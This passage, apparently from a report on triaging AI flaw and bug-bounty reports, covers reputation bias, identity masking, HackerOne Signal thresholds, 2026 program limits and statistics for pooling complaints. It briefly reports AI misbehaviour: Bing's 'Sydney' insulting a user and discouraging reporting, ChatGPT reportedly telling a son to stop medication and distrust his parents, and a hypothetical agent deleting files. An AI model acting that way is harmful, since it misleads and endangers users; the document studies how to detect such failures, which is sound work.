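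Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested the effect with real submissions to a computer science conference in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017). Four reviewers read each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies.

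Both groups read the same papers, so this comparison also rules out the possibility that famous authors had written better ones. It doesn't show which group judged the papers more accurately, because nobody knew how good the papers were. The reviewers who saw names might have been right to give known authors the benefit of the doubt. In triage, a company can often find out later whether a report was valid, and so check how accurate its judgements were.

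### Which Windows bugs Microsoft fixed

Software engineering offers a closer comparison with triage. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7. They measured a reporter's reputation roughly as the share of that person's earlier bugs that Microsoft had fixed. Bugs reported by people with better reputations were more likely to get fixed.

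A reporter's reputation may well be a sound predictor of whether a bug gets fixed, since someone whose earlier bugs led to fixes has probably learned to pick important problems and describe them clearly. A model trained on Vista bugs used reputation and other details to predict which Windows 7 bugs would be fixed, and Microsoft fixed 68% of the bugs the model selected.

But a fix isn't the same as a valid report. Microsoft's engineers could see who had sent each bug, and their earlier choices had produced the reputation scores. If they favoured people they knew, those people would get higher scores, and the scores would then correctly predict that the engineers would favour them again. Bugs were also more likely to get fixed when the people handling them were on the same team or worked close to one another. In a survey of 358 employees, some respondents said the reporter's seniority and interpersonal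 skills also influenced which bugs got fixed.

Favouritism and good communication between colleagues could explain these patterns equally well, and the records can't separate the two. The peer-review experiments isolated the effect of a name by varying who saw it, but they had no later measure of which judgements were right. An AI developer could do both by giving the same report to two triagers, hiding the sender's name from one of them, and comparing their judgements with what the investigation found.

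### Language models as triagers

As report numbers grow, developers are likely to use language models for more of the first reading. Authors' names can affect a model's judgements even though it has no career to protect. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues collected 27,090 evaluations of economics papers from a language model while varying the supposed author's reputation, university and gender. The model's ratings distinguished strong papers from weak ones, but also favoured famous economists, prominent institutions and men.

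The source's nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models judge how much they agreed with statements on social and political topics. The models mostly agreed with one another when the statements had no named author. They agreed less with the same statements when the researchers attributed them to a Chinese person, and this was true even of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

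Neither experiment used flaw reports, and developers have since replaced the models involved. A team that uses a model for triage could test it directly by having it grade the evidence in 200 closed reports, each shown with no name, with a well-known researcher's name and with a new account's details. Because a model may grade identical text differently from one run to the next, the team should also repeat the version without a name several times. If changing the name moves the grades more than repeating the test does, the name is affecting how the model grades the evidence.

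The software can easily hide the reporter's name from a model by leaving that field out of the prompt. But a reporter can also write "I led safety research at a major laboratory" in the body of the report. Such a claim takes no effort to invent, unlike an account's history. The software should remove these claims before grading, and a person should verify them before giving them any weight.

### Credibility deficit

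In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a listener gives them less credibility than they deserve. She calls this testimonial injustice when the cause is prejudice about the kind of person speaking. An innocent mistake about someone's reliability can also produce a deficit, but not an injustice in this sense.

Starting a newcomer's report at the 10% base rate doesn't create a deficit if 10% of newcomers' reports turn out to be valid. A triager does create one by also giving the newcomer's transcript less weight than it deserves. If the triager treats the backup transcript's likelihood ratio as 2 instead of 6 because the account is new, they will put the probability that the report is valid at 18% instead of 40%, and may close the report.

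People who write in a second language face a related risk, because awkward sentences can make a report look careless even when the model version, time and transcript are all correct. If the reporter uses an AI tool to improve the English, the report may look like the machine-written ones that have overwhelmed bug bounty programs. Either way, the triager is reacting to the writing, although most of the evidence is in the attached output. Letting people report in their own language and translating their reports would help.

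Poor writing may predict invalid reports in some queues, and a company can check this in its own records. It should compare reports that contain the same technical details, since badly written reports may turn out to be invalid more often only because they leave out the model version. If the difference then disappears, the triager should ask for the missing detail and ignore the grammar.

### The "Sidney" post

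In late November 2022 a user wrote on Microsoft's public support forum that "Sidney", an AI chatbot in the Bing search engine, had become rude and insulting. The user said it had also told them that there was no point in reporting it because nobody would believe them. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, journalists and other users published many similar conversations. Microsoft explained that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in 2020.

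A triager could easily have dismissed the original post. The user had no reputation as a researcher, and most people had never heard of a Microsoft chatbot with that name. A story about a search engine insulting someone also sounded unlikely. An outsider might reasonably have rated the post F4 or F6 on the Admiralty Code.

Someone inside Microsoft could have judged the report better, because they could have recognised "Sidney" as a misspelling of the real code name for an unreleased product. A person inventing a story would have been very unlikely to guess that name, so the detail that made the user look confused was good evidence that they had used the test version. It didn't prove that the quoted insults were accurate, but it was a strong reason to look for the conversation in the test logs.

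The post doesn't show whether the responsible team saw it or whether reading it would have changed the launch. A support forum is a poor route for such a report, since the volunteers who often answer there may not know the code names of unreleased products. A triager who can't interpret an unfamiliar name should pass the report to somebody who can before grading it.

### Complaints about delusions

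Distress is harder to weigh because it can be both a reason to doubt a report and part of the evidence for it. *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (WIRED, 2025) describes 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission received between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. In a handful, people said the chatbot had contributed to delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. One mother reported that it had advised her son to stop taking prescribed medication and told him that his parents were dangerous.

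Suppose someone writes in a confused and frightened way that a chatbot has drawn them into a delusion. If the report were about a billing error, the confusion might make it slightly less likely to be accurate. Here, the triager would expect confusion if the claim were true. With invented numbers, if 60% of true reports of this kind and 15% of false ones show disordered thinking, the likelihood ratio is 4 in the report's favour.

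That ratio depends heavily on who sends the false reports. Some could come from people who already had delusions and included the chatbot in them, and their reports would look just as confused as the true ones. If most false reports were like this, the ratio would be close to 1, and the person's condition would be a reason to look at the conversation but not evidence of what the chatbot contributed.

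The triager can separate two claims that often appear in the same report. A user may say that the chatbot is a trapped spirit, and also that it told them so and encouraged them to leave their family. The triager doesn't need to believe anything about spirits to check what the chatbot wrote. With the user's permission, the company can read the conversation to see whether the chatbot agreed with the delusion, introduced it or tried to direct the user to sources of help.

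The conversation still won't show whether the chatbot caused the illness. That would require knowing how the person was before and what else was happening in their life, which a relative such as the mother may be better placed to describe. But a company can confirm that its model told someone to stop taking medication, and fix that flaw, without knowing what caused the illness.

### Masking the reporter's identity

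The simplest way to keep the two judgements apart is to hide the reporter's identity from the person who grades the evidence. Peer review does this when it is double-blind, or double-anonymous, which means the reviewer and the author don't know each other's names. Huber and colleagues conclude that double-anonymous review is a minimum requirement for an unbiased review process.

There is also some evidence that masking authors' names helps newcomers in practice. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 21,535 articles at 71 leading computer science conferences, some of which showed authors' names to reviewers. Articles by newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But the conferences chose their own review systems, so other differences between them might explain part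 of the gap.

In triage, software or a member of staff would remove the reporter's name, employer, account age and past scores, and replace them with a code number. The triager would then examine the evidence, record a grade or likelihood ratio with a short reason, and send any questions through the same software or person. The triager would see the reporter's identity and track record only after saving the grade. They could change the grade later, but would have to say what new evidence justified the change.

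The calculation then counts the reporter's record only once, in the prior. Suppose that a newcomer and the veteran send equally good transcripts, and a triager who can't see their names gives both a likelihood ratio of 6. Once the triager sees the names, the newcomer's prior of 10% rises to 40% and the veteran's 68% rises to 93%. A triager who saw the names first might have given the newcomer's transcript a 3 and the veteran's a 12. The results would have been 25% and 96%, widening the gap from 53 to 71 percentage points even though the transcripts were equally good.

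This largely answers the objection that masking throws away useful information. Peer reviewers may never be given the author's name, but a triager needs the best estimate of whether a claim is true, and that estimate should take the reporter's record into account. Samet similarly recommended a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the available information, including how often its source had been right. Icard proposes a formal system in which an officer first rates the message and then adjusts that rating for the source. A company that follows either proposal should still keep the original judgements of the report and the reporter on file, so that it can find out later which one was wrong.

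The strength of some evidence depends on who is reporting it, such as a log that the sender could have forged or an employee's account of internal records. The masked triager can grade a log on the assumption that it is genuine and note that its authenticity needs checking. The intermediary can reveal a relevant fact, such as "the reporter has access to this system", without giving a name.

Masking will also be imperfect. A researcher may mention an earlier paper or use a recognisable testing tool, and a non-native speaker's writing will still look non-native. Removing these signs from every report takes time, and an urgent report shouldn't wait for it. Masking also shouldn't hide from the company's safety staff that a user is in danger. A reasonable compromise is to mask standard form fields automatically in all reports, which takes almost no effort, and to edit the text by hand only in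 a random sample.

The sample would also show whether the extra work is worthwhile. If triagers give the same evidence grades with and without names, editing the text achieves nothing. If the grades differ, the company can add the reporter's record to both sets by the same formula, then check which set better predicted the results of later investigations.

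## Reputation scores and submission limits in bug bounties

Bug bounty programs increasingly check a reporter's record before anyone grades the evidence, whereas masking hides the record until afterward. Someone whose score is too low may be unable to submit a report at all, however good its evidence. HackerOne's system is the best documented.

### How HackerOne scores a reporter

A new account starts with 100 reputation points, then gains or loses points as companies close its reports. HackerOne's *Reputation* gives these values, among others:

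| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged (accepted as a real problem) or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was not yet public | +2 |
| Informative (no security action needed) | 0 |
| Closed by the reporter as not applicable | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's average payment. Because points accumulate, a careless person who sends many reports can have as many points as a careful person who sends few. Signal, which is meant to tell them apart, is the average number of points per closed report, excluding bounty points, on a scale from −10 (all spam) to 7 (all resolved). HackerOne leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports the sender closed, and calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed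 reports. When a program sets a minimum Signal, only the last 365 days count.

HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both have 141 points, though Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09. These figures fit if Alice had eight resolved and two not-applicable reports, and Bob had 13 resolved and nine not-applicable. Each would then have 46 points from report outcomes and 95 from bounties. Bob would have found more real bugs, but 41% of his reports would have been not applicable, compared with 20% of Alice's.

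HackerOne rates Alice's track record above Bob's. The track-record formula from earlier, with a base rate of 10% and k = 10, gives a 45% chance that Alice's next report is valid and a 44% chance for Bob's. Alice's rate is higher, but Bob's record is more than twice as long, so the two differences almost cancel out. Signal doesn't depend on the length of a record once it passes the minimum. Someone with only four reports, all resolved, gets a perfect 7.0, while the formula gives a 36% chance that their next report is valid.

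Signal also leaves out informative reports, so someone with five resolved reports and 45 informative ones has a Signal of 7.0, although only 10% of their reports led to a fix. That may be fair to the reporter, since many informative reports are accurate, but each one still takes a triager's time. The problem is worse for AI failures, because a security team could close many true accounts of bad model behaviour as informative. Signal would then provide almost no information about how well a person reports such behaviour.

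### Thresholds and trial reports

HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* lets each program choose a minimum from −1.0 to 7.0, or none. It is easier to see what these numbers demand by converting them into validity rates. If all of a person's counted reports are either resolved or not applicable, the Signal is 12 times the resolved share, minus 5:

| Minimum Signal | HackerOne's guidance | Resolved share needed |
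|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Excludes only consistently poor recent records | 33% |
| 0.0 | Long-standing default for most programs | 42% |
| 1.0 | Formerly called "Strict" | 50% |
| 3.0 | Above this, very restrictive | 67% |

If the failed reports were spam instead, a Signal of 1.0 would require 65%.

People below a program's minimum can still submit trial reports, though some programs don't allow them. Everyone has three, shared across all the programs whose minimum they don't meet. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, all three are restored as soon as a company accepts one of the person's reports on any program. A trial report that duplicates an accepted but undisclosed one restores only one trial. Someone who uses all three without success has to wait up to 90 days.

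Sources describe this rule differently because it has changed. An older, undated version of HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* allowed five reports every 30 days. In July 2026, GitHub told researchers that they would get up to four initial submissions. HackerOne's current help pages, also undated, give a limit of three. That limit probably came after GitHub's announcement, because Lee wrote in November 2026 that companies had received new controls over thresholds from October onward.

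Three attempts aren't many for a beginner. If each of a newcomer's reports has a 10% chance of being valid, the chance that all three fail is 73%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. An accurate report that the company closes as informative also uses up one of the three attempts.

### How well Signal predicts a valid report

HackerOne's 2015 post *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* reports that the top 10% of researchers by reputation had found 80% of the valid vulnerabilities, while the bottom half had sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. Using these figures as evidence that reputation predicts validity is partly circular, because researchers get into the top 10% by sending valid reports. They would account for many of the valid reports even if their scores didn't predict whether their next report would be valid. The post doesn't include a proper test, which would compare each researcher's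 score on the day they submitted a report with the verdict on that report.

Its comparison of private and public programs comes closer, because companies invite researchers to private programs based on their reputation, before seeing their reports. In private programs, 85% of reports were resolved, duplicates of resolved reports, or accurate but not worth fixing, compared with 53% in public programs. However, the programs may have differed in other ways, and the private programs' reviewers knew that the researchers had been invited for their reputation.

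According to the same post, invalid reports fell from 53% of the total to 39% after HackerOne introduced reputation scores, and to 36% after it also limited how many reports people with low scores could send. Most of the improvement came before the limits. Researchers may have checked their work more carefully once mistakes lowered their scores. But there was no comparison group, and the platform was growing quickly at the time, so other changes may have contributed.

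By 2016 the share of reports that were invalid had fallen to 28%, and 10% of researchers submitted half of those invalid reports, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. This is a good argument for limiting the small group of researchers who repeatedly submit invalid reports, but a weaker one for limiting newcomers, because the figures don't show how many of that group were new.

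Verdicts may also depend on the reporter's reputation, which would make any reputation score look more predictive than it is. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 published HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, both reporters had the same reputation score.

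One example is a pair of reports about clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks people into clicking on a hidden page. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem for a reporter with 8,342 reputation points, while Kubernetes closed a similar report as "informative" when it came from someone with 44. The difference may reflect risk rather than favouritism. Kubernetes said an attacker couldn't change anything sensitive on its site, and the same flaw can pose very different risks on two websites. The scores also came from the reporters' profiles, so they could include points earned from these same reports.

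Zheng and colleagues then used a language model trained on past verdicts to find borderline cases. Among the reports the model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from the half of reporters with higher reputations and 31% of those from the other half. They conclude that reviewers are more lenient towards people with high reputations.

Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the gap in borderline cases reflects the overall gap in acceptance between the groups. The model's error rates imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all published reports from the first group and 79% from the second. In both groups, rejection by the model cut the odds of acceptance to between a ninth and an eighth, so the overall gap would produce about the gap seen in borderline cases. The overall gap could come from better reports, leniency or both, and as with the Windows bugs, records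 of past decisions can't show which.

### Limits that programs introduced in 2026

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, normally received six or seven vulnerability reports a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. Between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026 it received more than 30. The project responded by requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, as it explained in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). People with no score could still submit reports until 19 February, when the project closed that route too and told new researchers to contact its security release stewards through a Slack channel.

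GitHub raised its minimum Signal and split its bounty in two. From 27 July 2026, researchers who have proved themselves can join a permanent invitation-only program that pays much more:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) notes that a critical finding previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public program. To qualify for the new VIP tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. This is a more useful measure than Signal because it accounts for severity and worthless reports don't count toward it. But a newcomer's first critical finding earns at most a third of what an invited researcher gets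 for the same bug.

Google's October pause of its open-source bug bounty applied to everyone. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. It still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and Markovic writes that some product flaws can go through Google's cloud bounty instead. Google has promised an update in early 2027. A reputation threshold would have kept the program open for people with good records, so the pause is harsher on them, although it doesn't disadvantage newcomers in particular.

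Since June 2026, Apple has capped the number of reports each researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day wait for anyone who reaches the cap. Apple hasn't disclosed the limit. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* relays the case of Bynario, a seven-person security firm that had reported eight vulnerabilities in 2025 and five more in 2026. Using ChatGPT, it then found more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks. The cap blocked its report of a Screen Sharing flaw that could let an attacker take full control of a Mac. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, puts the flaw's estimated black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.

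Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* asked about the case. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a macOS security notice later credited the firm's founder and two other researchers with finding a vulnerability. Apple says that researchers can easily request a higher limit, and Bynario could perhaps have avoided the problem by sending its most serious finding first. But even an accurate researcher will reach the cap on open reports sooner if Apple takes longer to close them.

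### What a threshold saves and what it loses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer receives 200 flaw reports a month and spends an hour on each:

| | Reporters who meet the threshold | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80 | 120 |
| Valid reports | 32 (40%) | 6 (5%) |
| Hours per valid report | 2.5 | 20 |

A threshold with no trial reports saves 120 hours a month but loses six of the 38 valid reports. The threshold looks like a good choice if each of the six is worth less than 20 hours of an engineer's time.

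Severity can reverse this result. Let a missed minor flaw cost the equivalent of 10 hours and a missed serious one 2,000, because of the harm to users and the emergency work afterwards:

| Share of the lost valid reports that are serious | Monthly cost of losing them | Effect of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | Saves 60 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 120 hours | Breaks even |
| 1 in 20 | 657 hours | Costs 537 hours |

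At the break-even point, the threshold blocks one serious report about every 33 months. A manager could easily run it for two years, see only the hours saved, and conclude that it does no harm. The company won't know what it is missing unless it checks a random sample of the rejected reports.

The calculation overstates the loss if somebody with a better score soon reports the same flaw. That is fairly likely for a bug in public code that many people are scanning with similar tools, but much less likely for a flaw in a conversation that only one user has seen.

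A threshold also blocks reports before anyone reads them. In the earlier calculations, a replay put a newcomer's report ahead of a veteran's untested one, but nobody would replay a blocked report. A triager would never see the transcript of the deleted backups, because it came from an account an hour old.

An exception for evidence of serious harm would recover much of the loss. Reading each of the 120 reports for five minutes and then spending a full hour on 12 of them would take 22 hours, compared with 120 hours if every report got a full hour. The reader should look for a complete transcript or a real session identifier, since anyone can label a report "critical".

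### Newcomers, farmed scores and returning accounts

Beginners need a reputation to get a fair reading, but they have to submit valid reports to build one. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), nine of the bug hunters interviewed, including some with high reputations, said that companies did not or would not take their reports seriously if they lacked reputation. Trial reports help people who intend to keep hunting for bugs. They do little for someone reporting that a chatbot told a relative to stop taking medication, because that person will probably send only one report in their life and has no use for a score.

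HackerOne's Signal also combines reports of all types, so somebody can meet an AI program's threshold entirely by reporting bugs in web pages. Some of the skills should carry over, such as writing clear steps and checking a program's rules. But web bugs usually either work or don't, so finding them gives people little practice in measuring how often a model fails. A developer could keep a separate record for each type of report, although the records would be shorter.

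People can also manipulate their scores. A resolved report earns seven points towards Signal whether the bug was trivial or critical, so four easy findings are enough for a perfect score. Someone can then send one worthless report for every resolved one and still have a Signal of 1.0. They can also avoid the penalty by closing a report themselves when the triager's first questions suggest that it is failing. This saves triagers time, but it makes the person's record look better than it is. Someone could also buy an account that already has a good score.

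Banned users can open new accounts. In 2026 Bugcrowd described people who rotated between accounts or used several at once to get around its penalties, and others who apparently sent reports to train AI systems on the platform's verdicts. Bugcrowd now bans accounts for mass submission or for ten or more invalid reports, limits how many reports poor performers can have open, and requires proof of identity for the paid programs it manages. Taken literally, the rule about ten invalid reports would ban the veteran from the earlier examples, who had 40 valid reports out of 50, so it would be fairer to limit the percentage of invalid reports than the number.

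Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* warns people not to use a document already linked to another account, including a banned one. HackerOne also requires identity checks for paid programs, but its *ID Verification* exempts programs that accept reports without paying. This division is sensible because people have less reason to invent reports when no money is offered, and somebody who fears retaliation can still report without an identity check. The checks can't establish who is using a verified account, so they don't prevent a person from lending or selling one.

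### The XZ backdoor

Some people earn trust in order to abuse it. From late 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent useful improvements to the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the power to publish new versions.

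In February 2024 the account released a version with a hidden backdoor. On many Linux servers, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoored version had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but not most servers.

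Jia Tan's record would have looked excellent under any scoring system until the backdoored release. Freund found the backdoor by measuring what the software did, without relying on the account's history.

Someone who reports bugs has much less power than a maintainer who can publish code. A false report from a trusted account usually wastes a few hours. The danger is greater if a high score gives access to unreleased models, or if triagers are willing to run a trusted researcher's attached program outside an isolated machine. A company can safely let a good record move a report up the queue, as HackerOne already does when it routes reports, but it should apply the same security checks to attached files whatever the reporter's record.

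### Whether limits are only a stopgap

Ellis accepts limits on AI-assisted reports and on people with low reputations as a stopgap, but calls them "the wrong answer" in the long term. Someone with a low score can still find a real vulnerability, and turning them away leaves the risk in place. They may not bother reporting to the company next time, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it at all. Ellis would rather improve the triage process itself and provide education and better tools for researchers.

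The case for limits is that reports wear out the people who read them as well as using up money. Node.js relies partly on volunteers, and more than 30 reports in a month was too many for its security team. The curl project's security team had the same problem in 2025. If the people who read reports give up, the project loses every valid report, including those from its best researchers, so a threshold that loses a sixth of valid reports is clearly better.

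The strength of each argument depends on whether the recipient can expand its triage capacity. HackerOne could. It received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, yet by October it was moving about 2.4 times as many through triage as in the previous October. Software agents now handle close to half of its reports, closing those that are clearly spam, duplicates or otherwise not worth pursuing. A person reviews the closure if the researcher comments on it. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. HackerOne still added identity checks and new threshold controls, so extra capacity didn't eliminate the need for limits. Google's pause also suggests that a large budget isn't always enough, particularly when some of the reviewers are outside maintainers.

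Large AI developers are more like HackerOne than a volunteer project. They have money and their own models, and their software can check a report's session identifier against the server logs before anyone reads it. A newcomer can pass that check as easily as a veteran. A permanent reputation threshold is hard to justify for these companies, although a temporary one may be reasonable during a sudden surge in reports.

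### Deposits, penalties and smaller rewards

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) explains why researchers send unchecked reports. In its model, a researcher spends time finding possible bugs and can spend more time checking them. Only valid reports earn a bounty, and there is no penalty for invalid ones. Checking takes time without raising the researcher's income, so the best strategy is to send everything.

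One study compared three remedies for invalid reports, assuming that 20% of discoveries are valid and that a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing it. With two kinds of researcher, one much worse at checking than the other, the best limit on reports per researcher improved the program's net benefit by 13%. Requiring a minimum accuracy, similar to a Signal threshold, improved it by 31%, and deducting money for each invalid report improved it by 52%. The deduction worked best because it let each researcher decide how much checking was worthwhile. These results come from a model with assumed numbers, and none of the remedies helped if bounties were too low.

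The model also suggests that a threshold, besides excluding some people, gives those who want to stay a reason to check their work. Someone who reports only once has no future score to protect, so most ordinary users of an AI product don't have this incentive.

A deposit is the closest existing equivalent to a deduction. According to HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*, researchers on some of the bounty platform's programs pay a fee for each report and get it back if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid report. The company may also give credit to researchers in its top 100 who have something urgent to report.

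If writing a report costs nothing, a sender who cares only about money will pay deposit d for a chance at bounty B whenever the probability of success is above

d / (B + d)

With a $50 deposit and a $250 bounty, submitting a report breaks even if it has about a 17% chance of being valid, so the deposit should deter most guesses. With a $10,000 bounty, the break-even chance is only 0.5%. To deter reports with less than a 5% chance of being valid, the program would need a deposit of about $526, which many honest researchers couldn't afford to risk. Deposits therefore work best for minor bugs, where a missed report also matters least.

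Smaller rewards have a similar weakness. If an AI tool can produce a report for $5, a $20,000 bounty makes the report worth sending if it has a 0.025% chance of success, and halving the bounty raises that threshold only to 0.05%. But an expert who needs $12,000 worth of time to find a difficult bug would have a reason to look for it at $20,000 and not at $10,000. GitHub pays invited researchers more, which reduces this problem for people it already knows.

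None of these requirements suits a report of harm from an ordinary user. Such a report usually earns nothing, so even a small deposit gives the person a reason not to submit it. A developer could charge for entry to a bounty that pays thousands of dollars and keep a free form for people who only want to say what happened to them.

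## Combining many reports from unknown people

A free form that only asks what happened will collect many short accounts with no transcript or session identifier, from people with no track record. One such account is very weak evidence of a fault, but several dozen can be strong evidence as long as the senders aren't all repeating the same story.

### How weak reports add up

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a coding agent has begun deleting files it should keep. An unsupported complaint about deleted files is weak evidence, perhaps 1.5 times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so each new complaint multiplies the odds by 1.5 again:

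| Independent complaints | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7% |
| 10 | 58 | 37% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 97% |

Complaints are independent in this sense if, once the triager knows whether the fault exists, one person's complaint doesn't change the chance that another person will complain. If all twenty people are repeating one viral post, the triager in effect has one report, and the probability stays near 1.5%.

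Even a small chance of a shared cause limits how strong the evidence from many complaints can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, without the fault, something else such as a viral post or a confusing new button would produce just as many complaints. The complaints are then at most 20 times as likely with the fault as without it (100% divided by 5%). If the probability of the fault was 1% beforehand, no number of complaints can raise it above about 17%.

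The multiplication also leaves out everyone who didn't complain. It would work if the triager had picked ten users and asked each of them. In a real queue, people choose whether to write, and a product with millions of users always attracts some mistaken complaints. Suppose eight people wrongly accuse the agent of deleting files in a normal week, and a real fault would raise that number to twelve. The ratio is still 1.5, but ten complaints is midway between the two numbers and leaves the probability at about 1%. Twenty complaints would raise it to 38%, assuming they arrive at random, instead of the 97% that multiplication gives. The triager therefore needs to know how many complaints to expect when nothing is wrong.

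### Testing whether reports are independent

In late 2025, posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT was no longer allowed to give medical or legal advice. OpenAI said this was false, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found no recent change on these topics in the company's policy log. The rumour seems to have started with an update to OpenAI's usage policies on 29 October. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated the update as a ban on legal advice. But the update mostly changed the wording, and ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. Many posts appeared to agree, but most of the people posting had probably read the same document or each other's posts. A triager could have tested the claim by asking ChatGPT a legal question.

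Timing is the easiest sign of copying to check. Copies of a viral post arrive after it, often within hours, so complaints from before the post are the most valuable. A sudden burst of complaints is ambiguous on its own, because a faulty update can also affect thousands of people on the same morning.

Shared links and wording also suggest copying, especially if several reports repeat the same mistake, such as a wrong version number. Different wording used to be a fair sign of separate authors, but a language model can now rewrite one complaint in forty ways within a minute.

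Triagers can legitimately use account history to judge whether reports are independent. If forty accounts that were opened in the same hour describe the same failure, the triager should count them as one person until there is evidence that they aren't. Otherwise, anyone could get a complaint taken more seriously by opening more accounts.

Drug regulators have dealt with duplicate reports for decades. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed 4.1 million duplicate rows out of 24.8 million before analysing the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects. Some duplicates remained because the same case had reached the regulator through several channels under different numbers. For one part of the analysis, they therefore treated reports about the same drug as a single case if the treatment date, event date,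 patient's sex and country all matched, which removed about 10% of those records. They warn that a match doesn't prove duplication. An AI developer can often identify duplicates more reliably, because two reports with the same session identifier are about the same session.

After grouping the reports, the triager can count each group once. If fourteen of the twenty complaints link to the same post, three share a paragraph and three look unrelated, there are five groups. The probability of a real fault is then about 7% instead of 97%. This may be too strict, because some people who read a post will then notice the same failure in their own sessions. Anyone who supplies a new session identifier has added evidence, so their report should count separately.

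### Comparing complaints across models

A triager can estimate the expected number of complaints from past weeks, but a new model has no past weeks. Drug regulators face a similar problem, since they don't know how many people take each drug. Their usual first step is disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about all the others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe several versions. The simplest is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

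PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For complaints about AI models, the four letters could stand for these invented counts:

| | Mention deleted files | Mention other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 30 | b = 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Other models | c = 40 | d = 19,960 | 20,000 |

Deleted files come up in 1.5% of complaints about the new model and 0.2% of complaints about the others, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 7.5. If complaints about the new model mentioned deleted files at the same rate as the whole queue, only about six would do so.

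Analysts usually flag a combination if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 93. Another common rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 1, and here it runs from about 4.7 to 12.

These thresholds are easy to reach. Three mentions of deleted files in the first 200 complaints about a new model would also give a PRR of 7.5 and pass all three tests. A company that tracks 50 kinds of failure across 20 models has 1,000 combinations to check, so if 2% pass by chance, it will get 20 false alarms. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the method as a first screen. Someone then has to check whether the problem is already known and read the reports to see whether the cases are similar. For the deleted files, an engineer would look for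 a shared operating system or tool and then open the sessions.

The PRR is calculated from complaints and doesn't account for how much people use each model, so a high PRR doesn't mean that the new model deletes files more often. Suppose an earlier version had drawn 10,000 complaints, mostly about slow answers, and 30 mentioned deleted files. Its PRR would have been 1.5. If the developer then fixed the slowness and total complaints fell to 2,000, the PRR would rise to 7.5 even though the same number of people had lost files.

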